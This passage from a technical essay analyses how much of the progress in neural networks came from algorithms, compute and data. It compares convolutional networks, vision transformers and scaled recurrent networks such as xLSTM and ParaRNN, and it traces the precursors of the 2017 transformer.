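D = β₁ + β_year · (Year − 2012) + β_data · ln(number of images)

Here σ rises from 0 to 1, so a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. The year terms stand for better algorithms. In this model, algorithms double effective compute about every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. The Shapley shares for some pairs of networks are:

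| Earlier network | Later network | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | No growth |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | No growth |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 (transformer) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 (transformer) | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all pairs, compute accounts for roughly 30 to 55 percent of the improvement. Data accounts for 10 to 30 percent where data sets grew, and algorithms account for the rest. Epoch AI puts the overall split at about 45 percent compute, 45 percent algorithms and 10 percent data. Algorithms contributed more in the early years, when budgets and data sets were smaller.

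These shares are much less specific to architecture than the 44-fold gain. As in the main formula of Ho and colleagues, better algorithms are represented only by the publication date, regardless of a network's design. For example, BiT-L is a very large ResNet with a different form of normalization, yet 31 percent of its improvement over ResNet-50 is attributed to algorithms. Much of that share must come from something other than a new architecture, probably better training.

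### Old networks with new training

Two groups tested this in 2021 by retraining ResNets with modern recipes. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues started with a 200-layer ResNet with 79.0 percent accuracy. Better training raised this to 82.2 percent, and two small changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4 percent. Training therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

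The individual improvements depended on one another. Training for 350 passes instead of 90 lowered accuracy by half a point, because the network overfitted. The longer training helped only after Bello and colleagues added regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its examples. Adding one form of regularization, dropout, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, but weakening another form then raised it by 1.5 points.

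Bello and colleagues also found better ways to choose the depth, width and image resolution. The resulting networks were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets on Google's TPU chips at similar accuracy. EfficientNet, partly designed by automated search, was the last step in the 44-fold gain. That gain was measured in FLOP and the speedup in time, so the two results are compatible, but EfficientNet's advantage was evidently smaller than comparisons with older ResNets had suggested.

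In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the 50-layer ResNet without changing its architecture. Their best training recipe reached 80.4 percent accuracy, compared with 76.1 percent for a standard recipe.

Some of that gain came from compute, because the best recipe makes 600 passes through the data instead of 90. But a shorter recipe, which makes 100 passes over smaller images and uses a little under 60 percent of the standard recipe's arithmetic, still reached 78.1 percent. Better methods therefore produced about two of the 4.3 points without any extra compute. Getting the rest took roughly 12 times as much compute as the short recipe.

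Wightman and colleagues then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer that has about the same number of parameters. They tuned one recipe for each network, with equal numbers of passes:

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network beats the other when both are trained with its own recipe, so the result of a single-recipe comparison depends on which recipe is used. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, because repeated ResNet-50 runs have a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. When each network is trained with its best recipe, the transformer leads by half a point. On a second set of test photographs, the transformer does at least as well as the ResNet with either recipe.

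### Convolution against attention at larger scale

The vision transformer owes its reputation to its results with large datasets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it was a few points less accurate than ResNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, but more accurate when both were first trained on a much larger collection, such as Google's internal set of 303 million labeled images. In one test with subsets of that collection, a small transformer did much worse than ResNet-50 when trained on 9 million images but better when trained on 90 million.

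The transformers' compute advantage was smaller when training conditions were similar. One of the large transformers scored 87.76 percent on ImageNet after 680 TPU core-days of training, while BiT-L scored 87.54 percent after 9,900. The transformer used about 15 times less compute, but the two training runs differed in more than architecture. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers under similar conditions, the transformers needed two to four times less compute for the same performance.

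The ResNets in that test were close to the 2015 design. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked what would happen if they modernized it. They used the Swin transformer as a guide, copied its design choices one by one and left out attention:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.1% |
| Modern training recipe | 78.8% |
| More layers in the third stage, and patches at the input | 79.5% |
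| A separate filter for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5% |
| Rearranged blocks, and filters of 7 by 7 instead of 3 by 3 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions, and fewer and different normalization steps | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing the resolution | 82.0% |
| Swin transformer of similar size, for comparison | 81.3% |

Training accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points and architecture for 3.2. Architecture's share is larger than in the study by Bello and colleagues because Liu and colleagues changed much more of the network. The finished design, ConvNeXt, stayed slightly ahead of the Swin transformer at larger scale. After training on about 14 million images, a ConvNeXt about the size of the largest Swin reached 87.5 percent accuracy, compared with Swin's 87.3 percent. The largest ConvNeXt reached 87.8 percent.

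Swin resembles a convolutional network in that it restricts attention to local windows and reduces the resolution in stages, so Liu and colleagues also built a version of ConvNeXt with the plain layout of the original vision transformer. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of that transformer's at each of three sizes. Most of the transformer's lead over the old ResNet therefore seems to have come from its training recipe and the design around the attention layers, both of which a convolutional network could also use.

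Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, took the comparison furthest. They trained NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labeled images and then trained them further on ImageNet. The loss on held-out images fell as a power law in compute, as it does for language models. The largest NFNet did about as well as published vision transformers with similar budgets:

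| Network | Type | TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

An additional technique in the final training stage raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4 percent.

Google rates a TPU-v4 chip, which has two cores, at 275 trillion operations a second, so 110,000 core hours supply at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Even at a third of peak speed, that is over 100,000 times the largest compute budget in Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM experiments.

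Accuracies this close to the top of the scale could hide a difference in efficiency, but probably not a large one. Among the transformers in the table, increasing compute from 120,000 to 280,000 core hours raised accuracy by only 0.25 points. At that rate, an architecture that needed only a half to a quarter of the compute would lead by about 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the table shows no such lead.

The choice of chip matters about as much as the remaining differences between the architectures. NFNets run especially well on TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, the largest NFNet would need about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints 250, apparently omitting the thousands), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14. Smith and colleagues also took the transformers' accuracies from other papers, and those models were trained on an earlier version of the same image collection.

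Smith and colleagues concluded that their work supports Sutton's bitter lesson, because compute and data matter most for a "sensibly designed model". They define this as a network that is expressive enough and lets the training signal pass through stably. The definition assumes that much architectural work has already been done. The plain 34-layer networks that got worse with depth would not have met it, and residual connections were part of the solution. The tie is good evidence that two mature architectures can be nearly interchangeable, but it doesn't reduce the 44-fold gain over AlexNet.

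### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still work on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. *VisionHOPE* (2026) lists several convolutional designs that followed the vision transformer, including MambaOut from 2025. *ViT-5* (2026) reports that better training allowed plain vision transformers to catch up with ConvNeXt, an improved convolutional network, at comparable compute.

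The broadest recent comparison uses medical scans. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer to fill in hidden parts of 2.1 million three-dimensional scans, then adapted both to specific tasks. The convolutional network did better at detecting abnormalities and at outlining organs and tumors across 34 data sets, while the transformer did better at classifying scans, retrieving similar ones and supplying a language model with information for written reports.

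Harsy and colleagues got much better results when they enlarged the transformer from 205 million to 674 million parameters. But enlarging the convolutional network from 102 million to 696 million helped only with detection, so they kept the smaller one. The final training run for that smaller network took about 500 GPU-hours, compared with 12,500 for the transformer.

This is the pattern one would expect if transformers made better use of large budgets, and it conflicts with the NFNet result. However, it comes from a development test with only nine data sets, and the training task may have suited transformers better. Harsy and colleagues suspect that it did in classification, where CT-FM, a convolutional network that other researchers trained with a different method, averaged 0.749 and their transformer averaged 0.748.

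Smaller studies also favor convolution where precise location matters or data is scarce. In *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), a ConvNeXt network scored 0.852 at finding changes between satellite images, compared with 0.833 for a vision transformer with 840 million parameters. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) found that vision transformers needed much longer training than convolutional networks.

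*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues that tested how well networks predict activity in the human visual system. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, which are close in accuracy, also did about equally well on this test under matched training. The training task and images mattered more than the architecture.

### How far the result carries over to language

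Results in vision give reason to distrust estimates that rely on an old baseline. In 2020, the transformer needed two to four times less compute than a lightly updated design from 2015, but this advantage largely disappeared against convolutional networks from 2021 and 2022. Estimates of the transformer's gain in language compare it with LSTMs that received far less development at large scale, so part of that gain could also come from using a neglected baseline.

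The same history weakens extrapolations from small experiments. Vision transformers do badly at very small scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2022 test by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when given the same compute as a 1989 convolutional network. In a larger test, a transformer did much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million training images but better with 90 million. Extending that trend to billions of images would have suggested a wide lead for transformers, but Smith and colleagues found almost no gap. They used a better convolutional network than the ResNets in the earlier test, so the trend for ResNets may well have continued.

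The objection that convolutional networks kept up only by borrowing from transformers is fair for ConvNeXt but weaker for NFNets. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers had already tried each of ConvNeXt's design choices in convolutional networks, but nobody had combined them before Swin provided a model to copy. NFNets appeared at about the same time as the first vision transformer papers, and Smith and colleagues left the architecture unchanged. Swin also borrowed from convolutional networks, since its local windows imitate convolution.

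A greater difficulty is that convolution suits images unusually well. Most of what identifies an edge or a texture is in neighboring pixels, and a network can combine these local patterns into larger ones layer by layer. In text, a word may depend on another hundreds of words earlier, and LSTMs are weakest at such long-range connections. Convolutional networks therefore had a built-in advantage in vision that LSTMs, the older architecture in language, lacked.

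Convolutional networks also never had the LSTM's speed problem. A convolutional layer can process every location in an image at once, so it suits graphics processors about as well as attention does. Because both architectures work in parallel, comparing them can show that attention is not essential for recognizing images, but it can't show how much processing text one step at a time slows a model down.

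ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure the benefit of using one architecture for several kinds of data, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Dosovitskiy and colleagues could use software written for language transformers almost without changes. Once an image is a sequence of vectors, a model can process it together with text, and improvements developed for one can help with the other. A laboratory working on both could therefore have good reason to choose the transformer even if a convolutional network were equally accurate.

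## Whether recurrent networks could have been scaled instead

Convolutional networks kept pace with transformers in image recognition. Since 2025, researchers have trained recurrent networks with up to 7 billion parameters, which provides a test of whether recurrent networks could have kept pace in language.

Recurrent networks are hard to scale because they must process a text one step at a time, which slows training. Error corrections must also travel back through every step during training. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) explains that these corrections can vanish or explode along the way, so the network struggles to connect distant words. The LSTM's gates ease this problem, but an LSTM must still process the text one step at a time.

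### Making the recurrence linear

One solution to the speed problem is a linear recurrence like Martin and Cundy's, whose steps a computer can combine in a procedure called a parallel scan. Its general form is h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + x_t, where A_t is a matrix. Getting from h_0 to h_3 in order takes three steps, but *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) shows how a scan does it in two:

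1. Compute A_1 · h_0 + x_1, A_3 · x_2 + x_3 and A_3 · A_2, all at the same time.
2. Multiply the first result by A_3 · A_2 and add the second result.

The scan does extra work because it has to multiply the matrices together. For a state of n numbers, each product takes about n³ operations. Martin and Cundy therefore allowed only diagonal matrices, so each number in the state depends on its own previous value and not on the others.

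On 2017 chips, the scan was worthwhile only for very long sequences. For a single sequence with 32 features, it was about a fifth as fast as a step-by-step program at 256 steps, three times as fast at 4,096 and 42 times as fast at 65,536. In a complete LSTM-like network that processed several sequences at once, it made almost no difference to speed at 4,096 steps.

But linearity saved time even without a scan. An LSTM multiplies its previous hidden state by large weight matrices at every step. A linear network can do its large multiplications for all positions in advance, leaving only simple arithmetic for the sequential part. Martin and Cundy cite claims of a roughly tenfold speedup over optimized LSTM software for two such networks. Balduzzi and Ghifary found in 2016 that linear versions of the LSTM and its simpler relative, the GRU (gated recurrent unit), did about as well as the originals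 at generating text. Recurrent networks suited to faster training therefore existed before the transformer, although nobody had tried them at large scale.

### The xLSTM scaling study

The largest test of a linear recurrence comes from a group in Linz, Austria, that includes Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) identifies three weaknesses of the original LSTM: it struggles to replace a stored value when a better one comes along, it can store very little, and the connections between successive hidden states force it to process its input one step at a time.

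They designed two new cells. The sLSTM keeps the connections between hidden states and still runs step by step. The mLSTM drops them and stores a matrix instead of a list of numbers. Apart from some normalization, its memory follows the rule:

C_t = f_t · C_(t−1) + i_t · v_t k_tᵀ

Here f_t and i_t are the forget and input gates, and v_t k_tᵀ is a matrix that stores the value v_t under the key k_t. Multiplying the memory C by a matching query retrieves the value. The update rule is linear in C, so the mLSTM can process all positions in parallel during training.

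Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared a network built entirely from mLSTM cells with a transformer based on Meta's Llama 2. They did 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP of compute. Most training sequences were 8,192 tokens long. Their FLOP counts include attention, which the usual 6ND rule leaves out.

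The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget. When each model was the best size for its budget, an xLSTM and a transformer of equal size had similar losses. But recurrence takes less arithmetic than attention on long texts, so a fixed budget could train a larger xLSTM. The xLSTM's advantage therefore seems to come from needing less computation rather than from learning better. The advantage was smaller for texts of 2,048 tokens than for texts of 16,384.

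The xLSTM's efficiency advantage may also shrink with scale. At 22 training tokens per parameter, loss fell with compute C as C^−0.050 for the transformer and C^−0.047 for the xLSTM. If that small difference is real, each hundredfold increase in compute reduces the advantage by about a quarter.

Beck and colleagues tested a design that members of their own group had invented, using a training recipe they had developed for it. They compared only loss, not performance on particular tasks, and did not include mixture-of-experts models. Nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the study. However, Beck and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shen and colleagues, who found that other architectures whose compute grows linearly with the length of the text scaled about as well as transformers.

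This is good evidence that a recurrent network can productively use nearly 10^23 FLOP. It is weaker evidence about the LSTM, because the mLSTM has a much larger memory and lacks the connections that made the LSTM slow.

### Solving a nonlinear recurrence all at once

Linear recurrences lack some abilities that nonlinear ones have. A simple test is parity, which means determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested single-layer networks on this task. Variants of the LSTM and GRU scored 100 percent. Mamba2, a leading linear design, scored 51 percent and a transformer layer scored 53 percent, both close to guessing.

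Danieli and colleagues, who work at Apple, found a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel at large scale. Instead of computing the hidden states in order, their method treats all of them as unknowns in one system of equations. If f is the network's update rule, a text of L tokens gives L equations:

h_1 = f(0, x_1), h_2 = f(h_1, x_2), …, h_L = f(h_(L−1), x_L)

Newton's method solves such a system by improving a guess:

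1. Guess every hidden state at once, as if the state before it were zero.
2. At each position, compute the residual r_l = f(h_(l−1), x_l) − h_l, which measures how far the guess is from satisfying the equation.
3. Compute the Jacobian J_l, which describes how much the output of f changes when the previous state changes slightly.
4. Find the corrections δ_l from δ_l = J_l · δ_(l−1) + r_l.
5. Add the corrections to the guess and repeat from step 2.

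The equation in step 4 is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can solve it. Everything else can run at all positions simultaneously.

As a small invented example, let f(h, x) = tanh(0.5h + x), with inputs of 1, 0 and −1:

| | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0.762 | 0 | −0.762 |
| After one iteration | 0.762 | 0.363 | −0.685 |
| After two iterations | 0.762 | 0.363 | −0.674 |
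| Computed in order | 0.762 | 0.363 | −0.674 |

The method always reaches the right answer within L iterations, but it would be slower than working in order if it needed that many. Danieli and colleagues found that three iterations were enough for their LSTM and GRU variants, both at the start and end of training. With 2,048 tokens, three scans take about 33 rounds, compared with 2,048 sequential steps. The backward pass needs only one scan because it is already linear.

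The Jacobians are the main difficulty. If the state contains 1,000 numbers, an ordinary Jacobian has a million entries for every token, and multiplying two of them takes about a billion multiplications. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by changing the cells so that each number in the LSTM's hidden state depends on its own past and the matching memory value, but not on the rest of the state. The feed-forward layers between the recurrent layers mix the numbers instead.

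Their software was up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step program, but that is a weak baseline. Mamba, an earlier version of Mamba2, is a more useful comparison. At 512 tokens, the LSTM variant's forward pass was about 1.5 times as fast as Mamba's.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, are skeptical of the method because nobody knows in advance how many iterations a new cell will need, and because the simplified cells are less expressive. They think ordinary sequential processing may prove more efficient.

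Other groups have since tried different methods. *ParaTTT* (2026) also uses repeated refinement but avoids building the Jacobians. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) combines LSTM updates in a tree instead of a chain, though its tests use artificial formal languages rather than ordinary text.

### Results at 7 billion parameters

Danieli and colleagues trained their two variants, a transformer and Mamba2 on the same web text. The largest models trained on 138 billion tokens, which takes about 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The perplexities were:

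| Parameters | Transformer | Mamba2 | LSTM variant | GRU variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 16.49 | 18.40 | 18.56 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 12.26 | 13.11 | 13.20 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.13 | 10.87 | 10.92 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 8.62 | 9.16 | 9.19 |

The recurrent variants improved relative to the transformer as the models grew, and overtook it. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the LSTM falling further behind as compute grew. If loss falls with compute C as C^−0.05, the smallest LSTM variant would need about 1.7 times as much compute to match its transformer counterpart, while at 7 billion parameters the transformer would need about 1.5 times as much to match the LSTM variant. But each training step took 715 milliseconds for the large LSTM variant and 520 for the transformer, so the two were about equally efficient in training time.

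On other tests, the 7-billion-parameter LSTM variant answered difficult science questions better than the transformer but was worse at identifying which noun a pronoun refers to.

The comparison also favored the recurrent networks because Danieli and colleagues gave them a small convolution and an extra gate, both borrowed from Mamba, but gave the transformer neither. The Primer architecture search had found that a similar convolution improves transformers too, so some of the recurrent variants' lead may not come from recurrence.

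Mamba2 had the lowest perplexity at every size, even though it failed on parity. Nonlinear recurrence may be useful for tracking a changing situation, but it doesn't seem necessary for predicting ordinary text.

### An independent test with an ordinary GRU

Mishra and colleagues wanted to show the value of their own recurrent design, and trained a GRU as a baseline. They ran the GRU sequentially, without the simplifications in ParaRNN. They trained all the models on 100 billion tokens, in passages of 4,096 tokens. The smaller models had 410 million parameters, and the larger ones were mixture-of-experts models with 7 billion parameters, of which 1.1 billion were active for each token.

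| | Transformer | Mamba2 | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, smaller models | 23.32 | 22.93 | 25.80 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, larger models | 14.94 | 13.73 | 14.80 |
| Accuracy at finding information in a text, smaller models | 34.6% | 27.4% | 15.3% |
| Accuracy at finding information in a text, larger models | 45.5% | 41.8% | 25.2% |

As in the Apple experiment, the nonlinear network was behind in perplexity at the smaller size and slightly ahead at the larger one, this time without simplified cells. But Mishra and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every architecture, which may have suited some better than others. They also cite earlier tests in which the GRU and sLSTM trailed transformers by up to 4 points of perplexity.

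Sequential processing slowed training, but not prohibitively. Comparing two of their speed tests suggests that the large transformer trained a little more than twice as fast as the GRU on passages of 4,096 tokens, and almost three times as fast on passages of 16,384 tokens.

The GRU's failures at retrieval are much more serious. On one test of extracting facts from documents, the larger GRU scored 5 percent and the transformer 67 percent. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, whereas a GRU has to compress the whole text into a short list of numbers.

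Mishra and colleagues attribute most of the weakness of older recurrent networks to this small memory, rather than to nonlinearity. They tested the idea in a 410-million-parameter network by adding a forget gate, a matrix-shaped memory 63 times as large, or both:

| | Small memory | Large memory |
|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | 33.45 | 26.41 |
| Forget gate | 26.95 | 22.97 |

The larger memory accounts for 53 percent of the improvement in perplexity by Shapley value, and the gate for 47 percent. The LSTM already had gates, but older designs lacked the larger memory. In a separate test with the parameter count held constant, enlarging the memory raised average retrieval accuracy from 20 to 27 percent.

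### The hindsight objection

These networks benefited from years of work on transformers. Danieli and colleagues built theirs by replacing the attention layers of a modern transformer, and trained them with recent data, recent training methods and 256 Nvidia H100 chips. Their largest runs took roughly 750 times as much compute as training the original transformer. A skeptic can say that this shows only that a recurrent network can do well in 2025, after researchers have learned from transformers how to build and train large models.

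The main ingredients have very different dates:

| Ingredient | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Newton's method | Centuries ago |
| Parallel scans | 1980s, with their use for linear recurrences described by 1990 |
| LSTM gates | 1997, with the forget gate added in 2000 |
| Matrix memories with learned keys and values | Early 1990s |
| Residual connections | 2015 |
| Linear versions of the LSTM and GRU | 2016 |
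| Newton's method combined with parallel scans in neural networks | 2023 |
| RMSNorm and the AdamW optimizer | Late 2017 to 2019 |
| Chinchilla split between parameters and data | 2022 |
| H100 chips | 2022 |

The mathematics was therefore old, and mathematicians had long used related methods to solve differential equations in parallel, so researchers could in principle have built ParaRNN's solver before 2017. But on the hardware of the time, Martin and Cundy's scan was slower than sequential processing for short texts. Newton's method needs several scans, so a linear recurrence was more practical.

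The later improvements to blocks and recipes matter less than the objection implies. Both sides of these comparisons benefit from better data and optimizers. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, reverting the main post-2017 components reduced a transformer's efficiency by less than a factor of three. If the effect on recurrent networks is similar, it cannot explain a gap of several hundredfold. The layout of alternating mixing and feed-forward layers with residual connections is probably more important. The transformer introduced that layout in its familiar form, but residual connections and feed-forward networks already existed, and neither requires attention.

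The objection is stronger against methods that need a transformer during training. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* describes one such method. A transformer learns what to remember at each point in a text, and the recurrent network then learns to reproduce those memories one step at a time. This avoids sending corrections through long chains of steps. The method worked better than standard training in small tests, but it depends on already having a parallel architecture.

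Nobody has trained a stack of linear or LSTM layers at budgets like those in the Apple study using only the components, optimizers and data available in early 2017. That experiment would answer the objection most directly. The existing results show that recurrence can work at that scale, but they don't show that researchers in 2017 would have known how to make it work.

### How much of the old LSTM's deficit comes from recurrence

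If the curves from Gundlach and colleagues hold, the one-layer LSTM they tested would need several hundred times as much compute as a transformer at 2023 budgets. At the compute used for Apple's largest models, the same curves predict about 75 percent higher perplexity for this LSTM than for the transformer, but the measured perplexity of Apple's LSTM variant was 4 percent lower than the transformer's. For the smaller GRU tested by Mishra and colleagues, the curves would predict a gap of about 85 percent, and the measured gap was 11 percent.

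These comparisons are rough because the studies used different texts and tokenizers, and the GRU is not an LSTM. Even so, the differences are too large to attribute to recurrence. The newer networks are also recurrent, but they alternate many recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues used a single recurrent layer and propagated errors back through only 32 tokens. No published ablation separates these choices, but together they probably explain most of the old LSTM's deficit in predicting text.

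The retrieval deficit is different because it comes from compressing a text of any length into a memory of fixed size. Larger memories reduce it, but Mamba2 still trailed the transformer. Mishra and colleagues got much better results by using attention in one layer out of eight and recurrence in the rest. Their larger Mamba2 hybrid scored 55.1 percent on retrieval, compared with the transformer's 45.5 percent, and also had lower perplexity. A scaled-up recurrent network would probably have needed some attention to look up exact details, but far less than a transformer uses.

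## How close researchers were to the transformer before 2017

Attention was available almost three years before the transformer, and by mid-2017 researchers had published most of the transformer's other parts too. If another group would soon have combined these parts, the transformer's inventors saved the field only the time that group would have needed, however much the transformer improved efficiency.

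### Attention with and without recurrence

In early neural translation systems, one recurrent network compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and another wrote the translation from it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a network that still read and wrote one word at a time but kept a vector for every source word. Before writing each word, it scored all the source vectors against its current state, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and used the weighted average. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8.

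Six months later, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, used a formula very close to the transformer's. Their network turns each stored item into two vectors, m_i and c_i, which act as a key and a value, and compares them with a query u:

p_i = softmax(u · m_i)

o = Σ p_i c_i

u_next = u + o

The last line is a shortcut like those later used in residual networks. The network repeats the lookup several times, and learned vectors encode the order of the items. On the Penn Treebank, it predicted words about as well as an LSTM. The main difference from a transformer is that only the query changes between lookups. The stored words never attend to one another, so "bank" has the same vector beside "river" as beside "investment".

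In *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016) put self-attention inside an LSTM. At every word, their network used all its earlier states instead of only the last one. With one layer, this lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 115 to 108. However, the attention scores at each step depended on a summary from the step before, so the network could not process the words in parallel.

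In June 2016 a team at Google removed the recurrence. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model uses dot products to match each word with related words in the other sentence, compares the matched pieces, and adds up the results. It was right 86.3 percent of the time with 382,000 parameters, the same accuracy as the LSTM with self-attention, which had 3.4 million. An optional self-attention step, which took account of the distance between words, raised accuracy to 86.8 percent.

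Parikh and colleagues noted that their model was easy to run in parallel, and one of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed the idea behind the transformer. But their model had at most one round of self-attention, and it output one of three labels rather than text.

### Fast weights in the early 1990s

A much older design also resembles self-attention. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks in which a slow network, trained in the usual way, continually rewrites the "fast" weights of another. In modern notation, the slow network produces a key k and a value v at each step and adds their product to a matrix W, as in the mLSTM but without gates:

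W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

If W starts at zero, applying it to a query q gives:

W_t q_t = Σ v_i (k_i · q_t), summed over all steps i up to t

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) proved in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that fast weight programmers are formally equivalent to self-attention without the softmax. Without the softmax, a network can add every item to one fixed-size matrix, but the items begin to interfere with one another once there are too many.

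### Parallel models without self-attention

Other researchers used convolution to avoid step-by-step processing. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) introduced ByteNet, whose filters skip more positions in higher layers, so a moderate number of layers can cover a long text. ByteNet beat the best recurrent networks at predicting text one character at a time.

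Facebook's translation system ConvS2S, described in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017), appeared in May 2017, a month before the transformer. It had position vectors, residual connections and a separate attention step in every decoder layer, and it processed all positions at once during training. It beat Google's recurrent system GNMT by 0.5 BLEU points from English to German and by 1.6 from English to French, and translated about ten times faster.

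ConvS2S uses attention only to connect the translation to the source sentence. Within each sentence, it uses convolution to combine information from different words, and six layers of filters five words wide reach across only 25 words. Replacing those convolutions with self-attention would have produced something very like a transformer. *Sockeye* (2017), a paper on a translation toolkit released that December, describes the attention in ConvS2S in the transformer's terms, as queries, keys and values with a single head.

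The remaining parts were also recent. Residual connections date from December 2015. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalization in July 2016. It rescales the numbers for each example separately, so it works for texts of any length.

The table shows how the designs from 2014 on differ:

| Design | Date | Self-attention | Parallel across words in training | Many layers that update every word | Writes text |
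|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention for translation | September 2014 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Memory network | March 2015 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| LSTM with self-attention | January 2016 | Yes | No | Up to three | Yes |
| Sentence comparison | June 2016 | Optional | Yes | No | No |
| ByteNet | October 2016 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ConvS2S | May 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

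### What the 2017 paper added

Vaswani and colleagues made a fairly narrow claim to novelty. They said their model was the first to turn one sequence into another using only self-attention to represent its input and output, without recurrence or convolution. They cited four earlier uses of self-attention, including one by Cheng and colleagues and one by Parikh and colleagues. Their main contribution was to make self-attention the way words exchange information in every layer.

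"Attention Is All You Need" also changed the attention operation itself, in part by dividing each score, the dot product of a query and a key, by the square root of the key length. If the entries of the query and key are random with a variance of 1, the score has a variance equal to the key length. With keys of length 64, scores typically differ from zero by about 8. A word that scores 8 points higher than another gets about 3,000 times as much weight, and the softmax output then hardly changes when the scores are adjusted slightly, so training slows. Dividing by 8 reduces the ratio to about 2.7.

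"Attention Is All You Need" also replaced the single attention head with eight. A single head produces one weighted average of its inputs, while several heads can each weight the inputs differently. Each head used vectors an eighth as long, so the total arithmetic stayed about the same. The paper also encoded positions with sine and cosine waves of different lengths.

Their ablations measured the effect of several of these choices on English-to-German translation, using a set of sentences reserved for development:

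| Change to the smaller transformer | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 attention heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of length 16 instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Learned position vectors instead of waves | 25.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Two layers in each half instead of six | 23.7 |

The position waves made almost no difference, and using a single head hurt performance less than removing dropout, a training technique AlexNet had used in 2012. None of the published ablations removed self-attention, residual connections, layer normalization or the division by the square root of the key length. The table therefore shows that some of the new details were dispensable, but not how much self-attention contributed.

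A comparison with ConvS2S gives a better idea of that, although the two systems differ in other ways as well:

| System | English-to-German BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |

On a logarithmic scale, ConvS2S had already achieved almost half of the reduction in compute from GNMT to the transformer, but only about a fifth of the improvement in translation. The transformer beat ConvS2S by 2.1 BLEU points, and using a single attention head lowered its score by 0.9 points in the ablation. A rival who tried self-attention with a single head would therefore probably still have beaten ConvS2S, and would have had a good reason to continue.

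### Reasons to think another group would have found it

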